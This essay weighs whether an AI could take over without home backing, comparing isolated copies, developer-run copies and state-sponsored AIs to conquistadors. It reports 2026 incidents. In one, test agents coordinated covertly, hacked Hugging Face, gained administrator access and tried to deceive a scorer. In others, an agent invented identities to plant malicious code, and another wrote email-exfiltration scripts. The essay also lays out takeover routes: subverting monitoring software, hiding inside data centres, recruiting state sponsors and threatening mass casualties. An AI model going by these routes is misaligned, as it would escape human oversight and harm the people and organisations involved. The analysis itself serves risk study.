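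Garcia had no state behind him, but unlike Jerónimo de Aguilar, the castaway in Yucatán, he raised an army. He took no territory, however, and his own allies killed him, apparently in late 1525. He had already sent some of the silver back to the coast with news of the raid, and Spaniards found some of his ornaments in Paraguay a decade later, according to the encyclopaedia article *García, Aleixo (?–1525)*. A castaway who died on the way inland, before sending anything back, would probably have left no trace, and nobody knows how many there were.

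## What could do for an AI agent what a home state did for the conquistadors?

According to premise 3 of the home-backing objection, a lone AI agent has nothing equivalent to home backing. This is nearly true of a single copy cut off from its developer, but much less true of an AI system that runs as many copies inside a developer or has a government on its side. Such a system could have far more supplies and reinforcements than Cortés had. But the people it would have to overcome control the chips, power stations and repair crews it needs, whereas the Aztecs had no way to attack Cuba.

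### Three kinds of AI actor

Writers on AI takeover often refer to "an AI" without saying how many copies are running or who pays for the electricity. Whether premise 3 holds depends on both.

An isolated copy is a single running instance of a model, on hardware its developer does not control, with no other copies or human allies. It is the closest match to the lone AI agent in the objection. Its position resembles that of Jerónimo de Aguilar, the castaway in Yucatán.

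A developer runs thousands or millions of copies of an AI in its own data centres. If those copies pursue aims the company did not give them while appearing to do their jobs, the company supplies them without meaning to, just as the ships Velázquez sent to Narváez ended up supplying Cortés.

A sponsored AI has the support of a human faction or state that provides chips, power or protection and expects something in return. The sponsor may know that the AI has its own aims, or may believe it fully controls the AI.

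### An isolated copy

An isolated copy of a model most urgently needs supplies, because it cannot run without chips and electricity. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Patel suggested to Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, that a model that had cost 100 billion dollars to train would be too large to run on a gaming computer hidden somewhere. Shulman replied that storing such a model was cheap but agreed that running it would take a lot of hardware.

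To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit into the fast memory attached to the chips. Shulman said that the leading Nvidia chips had 80 or 160 gigabytes of this memory, and he imagined a model whose weights took up 80 terabytes. A terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes, so the number of 80-gigabyte chips is:

80,000 ÷ 80 = 1,000

With 160 gigabytes per chip, the model would be spread over 500 chips. As Shulman noted, a model spread over that many chips could work on many tasks at once, so it would be more like a company of men than a single castaway.

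His 80 terabytes was a hypothetical figure, and a smaller model changes the result a great deal. Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) stored at one byte each. The file is then one terabyte:

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, so 13 chips

Seven 160-gigabyte chips or four 320-gigabyte chips would also hold it. These are minimum figures, because a running model needs some extra memory for the text it is working on. Even so, the requirement has fallen from a small data centre to roughly one or two servers.

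An isolated copy of such a model would therefore depend much less on any particular building or owner. It would still need somebody to generate electricity, replace failed parts and manufacture new chips. The smaller model would probably also be weaker. Shulman expected developers to distil many of a large model's abilities into a smaller one, but said that some would be lost.

An isolated copy's rivals would also have nearly all the hardware. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, report that about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. They add that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with projects working in the open. Kokotajlo was discussing how to verify that people were not cheating on a treaty between the United States and China, but an isolated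 copy would face the same disadvantage and would lack the government support that those cheats would have.

An AI agent could copy its weights as easily as any other file, but each new running copy would need more chips, so it could get reinforcements only as fast as it got chips. It could also try to recruit people. Shulman thought that an AI with money could hire them to act for it, but that even tens of billions of dollars would not build an army on the scale of a nation's.

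The isolated copy would have no legitimacy of its own. Like Cortés, it could claim to speak for a powerful organisation, but people today can often check such a claim within minutes by phoning the organisation.

An AI agent would start with more shared culture than Aguilar had when he landed. A model trained on human writing already knows the languages, laws and customs of the people around it, so the agent would not need an interpreter like Malintzin to find allies. But the society would still be other people's, and nobody in it would yet have any reason to obey the agent.

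### Copies inside a developer

In Shulman's main takeover scenario, AI systems do not need to escape. They gain control of the software meant to monitor them, while people keep building computers and robots, believing all is well. He pointed out that giant server farms are limited in number and easy to identify, so AI systems might do better to stay unnoticed inside them and let people keep providing the machines. The AI would then have ample supplies from the start, paid for by the people it means to overcome.

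Copying would also replace most of what reinforcements did for the Spaniards. Pizarro had to wait months for Almagro's men, but a developer can start another copy wherever it has free chips, and the new copy has all the training of the old one. In April 2025, Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* about *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario they had just published with colleagues. Kokotajlo spoke of about a million superintelligent copies (better than the best humans at everything), each thinking some 50 times faster than a person.

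Such a population could not grow without limit on the same hardware. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, suggests that AI systems might at first fit more copies onto their chips by making their code more efficient or distilling themselves into smaller models. Eventually they would use up these savings and need more chips and power to add copies. The conquistadors, by contrast, could gain men without gaining supplies, since a volunteer could come ashore without a horse.

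Common weights are a more doubtful substitute for shared culture. Copies of one model have the same knowledge, habits and ways of expressing themselves, so they have more in common than any two Spaniards did. Alexander compared them to ants and other social insects, whose shared genes give them shared goals. Kokotajlo told Patel that any group of humans would be more diverse than the AIs in a data centre, because the AIs would "mostly be literal copies of each other". In October 2025 he told Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their best one to three models, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

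Copies with the same weights may still have different aims, though. Alexander acknowledged that copies would cooperate best if their goals were not "indexical", that is, if they did not refer to whoever holds them. If every copy's goal is for the research programme to succeed, they all aim for the same outcome. But copies that each aim to be the one in charge are rivals, even though their goals are worded the same, much as Cortés and Velázquez were rivals because both wanted to govern Mexico.

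Developers constantly start and end individual instances during training, so Shulman thought the goals that survive it would probably have little to do with keeping one instance alive. Copies with such goals would be less selfish in this way, and easier to lead than Cortés's men, many of whom wanted to sail home with their gold. This guess about training is plausible, but developers would have to test it on real models.

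Even if the copies of one model agreed, different models might not. Shulman thought some AI systems might try to take over early because they expected a later generation to replace them. Miller imagines rival AI factions attacking before they are ready because they fear another faction will move first. In his scenario, they also recruit human allies to improve their chances. A Spanish company had a similar motive when it hurried to reach a country before the next governor's fleet.

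Patel doubted that a million copies of an AI would unite against humanity. He said people had often predicted that some class would act together because of its shared interests, and that it seldom did. Alexander replied that groups have conspired successfully against others when they were clearly distinct and much more powerful. Kokotajlo added that the copies would not need to be united, since the conquistadors had fought each other and still won.

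Beaten Spaniards could join the winning side, as Narváez's men joined Cortés, but two AI models from different developers might have no comparable reason to merge after a fight. The winner could run copies of itself on the loser's chips, so it might gain computing power without gaining allies.

Agreement alone would not make a million copies work well together either, which was Patel's larger doubt. Spaniards joined companies of a kind they already knew, but, as Patel told Kokotajlo, nobody has run an organisation whose members think so fast and multiply constantly. *AI 2027* allows the AIs six to eight months to work out how to organise themselves, while Patel guessed five years. Kokotajlo answered that at 50 times human speed, five years would give the AIs 250 years of experience, and that they could start by borrowing human institutions such as hierarchies with defined roles.

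The copies would have legitimacy with staff and customers because their work came from the company, but only while people thought they were loyal. Discovery might not end this advantage at once, just as Velázquez's suspicions did not stop Cortés. In *AI 2027*, the developer finds inconclusive evidence in mid-2027 that its AIs are misaligned, meaning that they have goals it did not intend. In one branch of the story, the company returns to an older, safer model. In the other, it applies a shallow fix that makes the warning signs disappear and carries on.

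### A sponsored AI

A sponsor could give an AI almost everything that Spain and Portugal gave their captains. In a scenario Shulman described, an AI that had gained control of its own weights could approach a country that was behind in AI and offer technology in return for workers, robots and server farms. He thought the offer could be very attractive, because the weights contain knowledge that might be "worth as much as the planet". If the first country refused, its leaders would have to consider that another might accept.

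Patel hoped no government would be foolish enough to agree. Shulman conceded that one might hope so, but said the AI could begin with benefits the other side could verify quickly, and might negotiate far better than any human politician. The danger he described also depends on distrust between the great powers. If the leading countries had agreed on limits and could check that each was keeping to them, a country that was behind would have less to fear from refusing the offer.

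Shulman used the conquistadors to support this part of his argument, and credited the analogy to an OpenAI employee, almost certainly Kokotajlo, who worked there until 2024. He added that the local allies who did most of the fighting later became subjects too. An AI could similarly leave much of the work of conquest to human factions pursuing their own interests.

A defender of premise 3 could point out that a sponsored AI is, by definition, no longer a lone agent. But an agent could start alone and find a sponsor later. Filipe de Brito found two sponsors in Burma, first the king of Arakan and then the viceroy at Goa. To save the premise, its defender would have to argue that no state or faction would agree to sponsor an AI.

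*AI 2027* describes a more powerful sponsor than those in Shulman's example. The AIs already have the trust of the American government, which wants to stay ahead of China. The government grants their request for special economic zones, where most regulations are suspended, and sends in human workers. Kokotajlo told Patel that existing companies, factories and military suppliers would take instructions from the AIs. This gives the AIs a rear base, a labour force and official permission. The AIs in Kokotajlo's scenario therefore have the backing of the strongest state in the world, although he called the conquistadors "non-state entities".

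The sponsor's law would also provide legitimacy. Soldiers and engineers would follow the AI's instructions for the same reason they follow other official ones. But a sponsor can change its mind, as the Portuguese king did when he replaced Albuquerque and the king of Arakan did when he besieged de Brito. An AI would be safest from this if its sponsor feared losing the technology, or if the AI controlled enough of the sponsor's industry and weapons to make removing it dangerous.

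| | The conquistadors | An isolated copy | Copies inside a developer | A sponsored AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | horses, powder and iron from colonies or Portugal | a few servers or more, with power and repairs from other people | the developer's data centres, for as long as it keeps them running | the sponsor's chips, power and workers |
| Reinforcements | recruits, purchased help and the soldiers of rivals | more copies, if it gets more chips | more copies, up to the limit of the hardware | more copies, and the sponsor's own people |
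| Legitimacy | a royal office, or a reasonable hope of one | none, apart from claims that people may check | the developer's authority, until people lose trust in the copies | the sponsor's authority, which it can withdraw |
| Shared culture | one language, law, religion and king | knowledge of human society, but no companions | common weights, without a guarantee of common aims | common weights among copies, and an alliance of interest with people |

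Premise 3 is nearly true of the isolated copy, which has little in any row except knowledge. The premise is false for the other two kinds of AI because they have working substitutes for supply, reinforcements and legitimacy. People provide nearly all of these substitutes and could in principle take them away.

### Where the supply line lies

The conquistadors' enemies could attack men and goods only after they had arrived. Manco Inca's forces could destroy relief columns in the mountains of Peru, but not the ships, horses and recruits in Panama. The ruler of Bijapur besieged Goa but could not threaten Lisbon. However badly a battle went, local forces could not attack the colonies that supported the Spaniards or the kingdom that supported the Portuguese.

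An AI trying to take over would have no such refuge. Its chips would sit in buildings with known addresses, draw power from a public grid, and be maintained by technicians who lived nearby. Shulman acknowledged that people could physically destroy the servers until the AI either had infrastructure that worked without humans or controlled human society. He called the earliest phases the most vulnerable.

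William Walker is a better precedent for this situation than Cortés, because his enemies could cut the river route that brought his recruits.

Losing outside supplies would also harm an AI more than it would have harmed Cortés. Without ships from the Caribbean he would probably have lost the war, but his men could have stayed alive in Tlaxcala on local maize. An ordinary town has nothing that could keep an AI running for long if the grid failed and nobody could supply replacement parts. A stored copy of the weights would survive and could be run again later, but it could do nothing until somebody started it.

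Several things could stop people from using this advantage. They might not realise they needed to, which is why Shulman expected an early takeover attempt to rely on secrecy. By the time they did, their hospitals, banks and armies might depend on the same data centres, so shutting the centres down would do great harm. Shulman also thought that an AI able to threaten mass casualties could deter a government from destroying its servers. When Patel suggested that governments would accept terrible losses rather than lose power altogether, Shulman answered that they might prefer an uncertain promise of good treatment to certain death.

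A state sponsor would give an AI agent a rear base. In the data centres of a nuclear-armed state, the AI would be about as far out of reach for other countries as Cuba was for the Aztecs. The base would not protect it from the host, which could still cut off its electricity.

Patel asked whether the AI's need for complex global supply chains would make it easy to disrupt. Shulman thought this dependence would help only a little if AI systems had secretly gained control while people were still building everything for them. He thought it would help mainly before a takeover attempt, when governments have an opportunity to regulate AI development because so few places can make advanced chips or house enough of them.

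The location of the supply line is therefore a strong reason to think that an open, early attempt by an AI without a sponsor would fail. It is a much weaker reason to think that trusted AI systems would fail, because nobody attacks a supply line that seems to serve their own side.

### When could AI systems do without people?

The supply line would stop mattering if AI systems could maintain and expand their own hardware. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines AIs as self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain the power plants, buildings and chips. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Over longer periods, they would have to find new materials and energy sources as the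 old ones ran out.

She wrote in January 2026 that AI systems clearly lacked the abilities needed for a self-sufficient AI population, but that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Her forecast depends on deployment as well as ability, since AIs that could in theory run a power plant would not count as self-sufficient if humans still ran all the power plants.

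Kokotajlo told Patel that misaligned AIs would not want a war with humans while they still needed humans to maintain their computers, because they would get "wrecked". Once self-sufficient, they could be more open about their aims. He asked Patel to assume an army of superintelligences in early 2028 and an American president eager to use them throughout the economy, and then to guess when AIs could do without people. Patel said he would have to work through the numbers, but suggested "maybe 2040". *AI 2027* allows about a year for this transition.

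The one-year estimate is based on bomber production in the Second World War. Alexander said American car factories took about three years to reach full production, roughly one bomber an hour. He and Kokotajlo guessed that superintelligences could convert modern car factories to making robots three times as fast, and have them producing a million a month. Patel objected that humanoid robots are much more complicated than bombers. Alexander replied that modern car factories are also more advanced than the bomber factories were. He thought there was only about a 20 per cent chance that events would move as fast as they do in the scenario.

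In October 2025, Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez a further reason to expect this speed. He argued that the best industrialists build factories much faster than ordinary managers, so human performance has probably not reached any natural limit, and superintelligence should exceed the best humans by at least a similar margin. He now estimated that it would be perhaps five times faster than wartime production, and said he had no direct data. His argument makes some speed-up plausible but doesn't establish whether it would be twofold or tenfold. Skill may also help less where a process simply takes time.

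When the United States converted its car factories in wartime, it had money, raw materials, a willing workforce and a government that wanted bombers. An AI would need similar backing to match that pace, let alone beat it, so the one-year figure is an estimate for an AI with that support. An isolated copy, or AIs that the public had begun to fear, could not expect the same cooperation from governments and factory owners.

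Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the AIs would at first depend on the human economy and pay millions of people to work in their factories and special zones. Unskilled workers could do much of the work, because an AI could watch through a worker's phone and explain where each part went. Robots would gradually take over.

His dates have since moved somewhat later. In *AI 2027*, a company fully automates AI research by mid-2027, but Rodriguez and Cox report that by July 2026 his median estimate for this was the end of 2028. The group he directs, the AI Futures Project, later published *AI 2040*, a scenario it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Adding a year for the robot economy would put self-sufficiency at around 2031 without such a delay, still well before Patel's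 2040.

Other informed people expect a much longer wait. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra about the same milestone, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives less than a 10 per cent chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

Lee bases this on his reporting about self-driving cars and delivery robots. In about 2020 he visited a company whose sidewalk robots already seemed to work well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but the robots were still far from common. He thinks humanoid robots have further to go. Their hands are much less sensitive than human ones, and many would need frequent repair, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. For most jobs it may remain cheaper to have a specialised machine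 do 99 per cent of the work and pay a person to do the rest.

Chip factories also rely heavily on tacit knowledge that experienced workers have but textbooks don't contain. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and manuals intact. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable AIs could work out what was missing by experiment. She also thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware. If so, progress in AI would remove the main obstacle, and forecasts based on the slow growth of earlier robots would be too pessimistic.

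They disagree partly because self-sufficiency requires doing all of the work, including the last few per cent. A mine in Chile may need only a handful of people, but they have to be on site. Cotra guesses that sustaining the current population of AIs takes tens of millions of people, and she would like researchers to measure the number and track it over time. If it fell to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough to keep a hostile AI going.

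An AI might therefore take control long before it could survive without people. Cotra considers this plausible, although AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they could kill everyone and survive. The Spaniards in Peru and Mexico never became self-sufficient in her sense, since they lived on food, tribute and labour from the people they had conquered.

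## Have AI agents so far acted alone and on their own resources?

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, AI agents often worked in groups, and they ran on their testers' computers. The largest was a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part while OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills. They used other people's accounts and machines, but OpenAI supplied the computing power that kept them running.

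### How the agents found each other

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning that agents write down as they work. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, and they warn that those agents made mistakes.

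From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to work in isolation from the others and break into a program through one particular security flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in. According to OpenAI, the 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

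On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used a shared software service to leave a request for help where other agents could see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents were probably fewer than one in ten of those OpenAI had launched.

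The agents soon divided up the work. The agent that had started the message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and that agent then sent out hundreds of assignments. Others set up mailboxes, rules for vetoing plans, and digital signatures to prevent impersonation. The system often worked badly. Agents interfered with each other's files, and one gave other agents only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal.

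The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 11 July the agents began running their own commands on its servers, and by early the next day they had administrator-level access to parts of its systems. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been using the board for several hours took part in the attack.

### What were they trying to achieve?

Fortune (2026) reported in July that during the attack the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, also describes agents trying to find or steal solutions.

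Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer, the program that marks ExploitGym, worked. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution and had worked out what the final answers should be. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any answer obtained by cheating, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

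The two explanations overlap. Among 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, an automated analysis found that 97 had expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but they fit the agents' earlier work, which was mostly about deceiving the scorer.

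Neither motive was a plan to seize power. The agents looked for more access and tools, and 66 of the 100 expressed a general interest in shared infrastructure or login details, but they seem to have wanted these things in order to pass a test. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few had ethical doubts, though these rarely stopped them.

### Who kept them running, and what stopped them?

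The agents ran in OpenAI's research environment, and OpenAI set each agent's computing budget. It also unintentionally supplied reinforcements by launching more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Many of the new agents found the message board and joined the others.

The agents obtained some resources outside OpenAI. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI updated its initial report to include the agents' limited use of four accounts on outside services. The agents stored files in an account belonging to a user of another company. They also took over a rented machine that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open to the internet. According to OpenAI, they used the machine to send requests, pass on results and launch parts of the attack. This let them run commands from outside OpenAI, which is very different from running another copy of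 the model there.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think that some outside process probably shut them down before their budgets ran out. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

OpenAI had not yet realised that its agents were responsible. Its monitoring raised an alarm about activity on its own systems on 19 July, and the company linked this activity to Hugging Face the next day. By then, agents had gained administrator control of a computing cluster in OpenAI's research environment. Some of them ran on a different internal model and had got in using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and rebuilt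 the affected systems. By 29 July it had shut down the whole family of research models used in the attack.

OpenAI could have acted sooner, as it missed several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious activity, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the service they were using to communicate. OpenAI replaced the service, which erased their messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

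The agents had a new message board the next day. OpenAI believes training had rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels, which probably made them quicker to think of this. Erasing the messages therefore did not remove the agents' habit of looking for each other, which was now part of the model's weights.

### The British tests of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident in the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, spread across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

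Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code. No one had instructed it to deceive anyone. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with directions to accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them.

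These agents ran on AISI's research machines and did not try to break out of them. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The only resources they gained were accounts and files on other people's services.

People stopped the most serious attempt. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure environment. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and ended every run within an hour of the alert. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), which summarises AISI's technical report, none of the misbehaving Mythos 5 agents solved the challenge, partly because some used up their allowance of tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes.

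AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from so few events under such unusual conditions. It could not tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

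### Cases from later in 2026

In October about 40 agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a difficult mathematics test. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which relays a report by the news site BleepingComputer, a firm called Trajectory Labs had started the agents, asked them to obtain official answers to problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. Epoch AI set up a channel for the agents to contact its staff, and they sent 487 messages in three hours. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The experiment's design accounted for the number of agents and much of their persistence.

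Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a single agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI, which disclosed the incident on 18 November, suspected but was not sure that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions.

Many more cases may exist. In September, Parekh (2026) relayed in *AI* an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, many of which may turn out to be minor. In November, California sued OpenAI. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that the state alleges the company had admitted to at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits. OpenAI disputes the suit.

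### Is the "lone" agent already out of date?

A group of agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, which makes it hard to picture a rogue AI as one program acting alone. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. For some experiments, an agent had to risk failing its own task so that others could learn from the result. One agent with a large budget left wrote "Sacrifice rational" after concluding that its chances of passing were already close to zero.

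The attack provides some of the first practical evidence on whether copies of a model would work together. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of one research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents often understood each other's very terse messages at once, perhaps because their weights were the same or similar. The investigators did not notice any agents free-riding on the others' work. Some agents gave up their own runs, which fits Shulman's guess that training would leave models with little attachment to any one running instance.

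But these agents could cooperate unusually easily. One agent could pass its test without making another fail. Many volunteers for the risky experiments thought they had already spoiled their chances, and others hesitated or withdrew when they had more to lose. OpenAI had also trained the research model to collaborate. The episode is therefore good evidence that copies can quickly organise themselves around a shared problem, but weak evidence that they would stay united if they had to divide power or scarce computing time.

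The agents didn't always need a group, either. One agent caused most of the trouble in AISI's tests. Individual agents found the weaknesses that gave access to Hugging Face, and hundreds of others then exploited them.

"Lone" can also mean that an agent has no sponsor, however many copies are running. The idea of a lone agent is not out of date in that sense, but the Hugging Face agents do not fit it. They ran inside the developer they were disobeying, which had launched every copy and paid for the computing.

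### How much did they still depend on their developers?

The agents in the July incidents could not continue once their operators decided to stop them. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, and OpenAI shut down the research models. The agents could also lose the resources they had picked up elsewhere, because the owners could revoke a password or close an account.

The Hugging Face case also shows that this power is of little use to an operator who does not know when to use it. OpenAI began to contain the agents almost two weeks after the new message board appeared and a week after the attack ended. If some other process had not stopped the coordinators on 12 July, Hugging Face would have faced a much larger force when it tried to shut them out the next day.

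The agents also gained access to systems that their developer used to control its computers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in November that they "took control of a large part of OpenAI". OpenAI itself reported only that they had administrator control of a research cluster, with no effect on customers' data or products. Still, an agent with that kind of access might be able to start more copies of itself or make itself harder to shut down, and its dependence on the developer's hardware would then offer less protection.

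Like Cortés, the agents disobeyed their sponsor while using its resources. But once Cortés had left Cuba, Velázquez could not take back his ships and food without sending an army. The agents needed more computing power from OpenAI for every step, so OpenAI could have cut them off at any time. For most of July, however, it did not know they were disobeying.

It is less clear what would happen if agents tried to become independent. In these incidents they were trying to complete a task, and an agent that expects its work to end when it submits an answer has little reason to look for somewhere permanent to run. Their failure to acquire their own hardware is therefore weak evidence that doing so would be difficult. A system trying to survive would have had reason to copy its weights elsewhere before doing anything as conspicuous as attacking another company.

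Some people close to these events expect later agents to get further. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that might be the last. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that his warning drew new attention in November, when failures disrupted Microsoft, an American airline, a bank and the US aviation regulator. Investigators and the companies attributed those failures to ordinary technical faults and found no sign of an attack.

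A botnet would give agents resources that no single owner could withdraw, but they might still need their developer in order to run. Most hijacked computers would lack the fast memory that a large model needs. The agents could use these machines to store files, send messages and launch attacks while the model ran in a data centre. To keep running after the developer switched the model off, they would need a copy of its weights and control of suitable servers. They would also have to hide from the servers' owners or persuade them to help.
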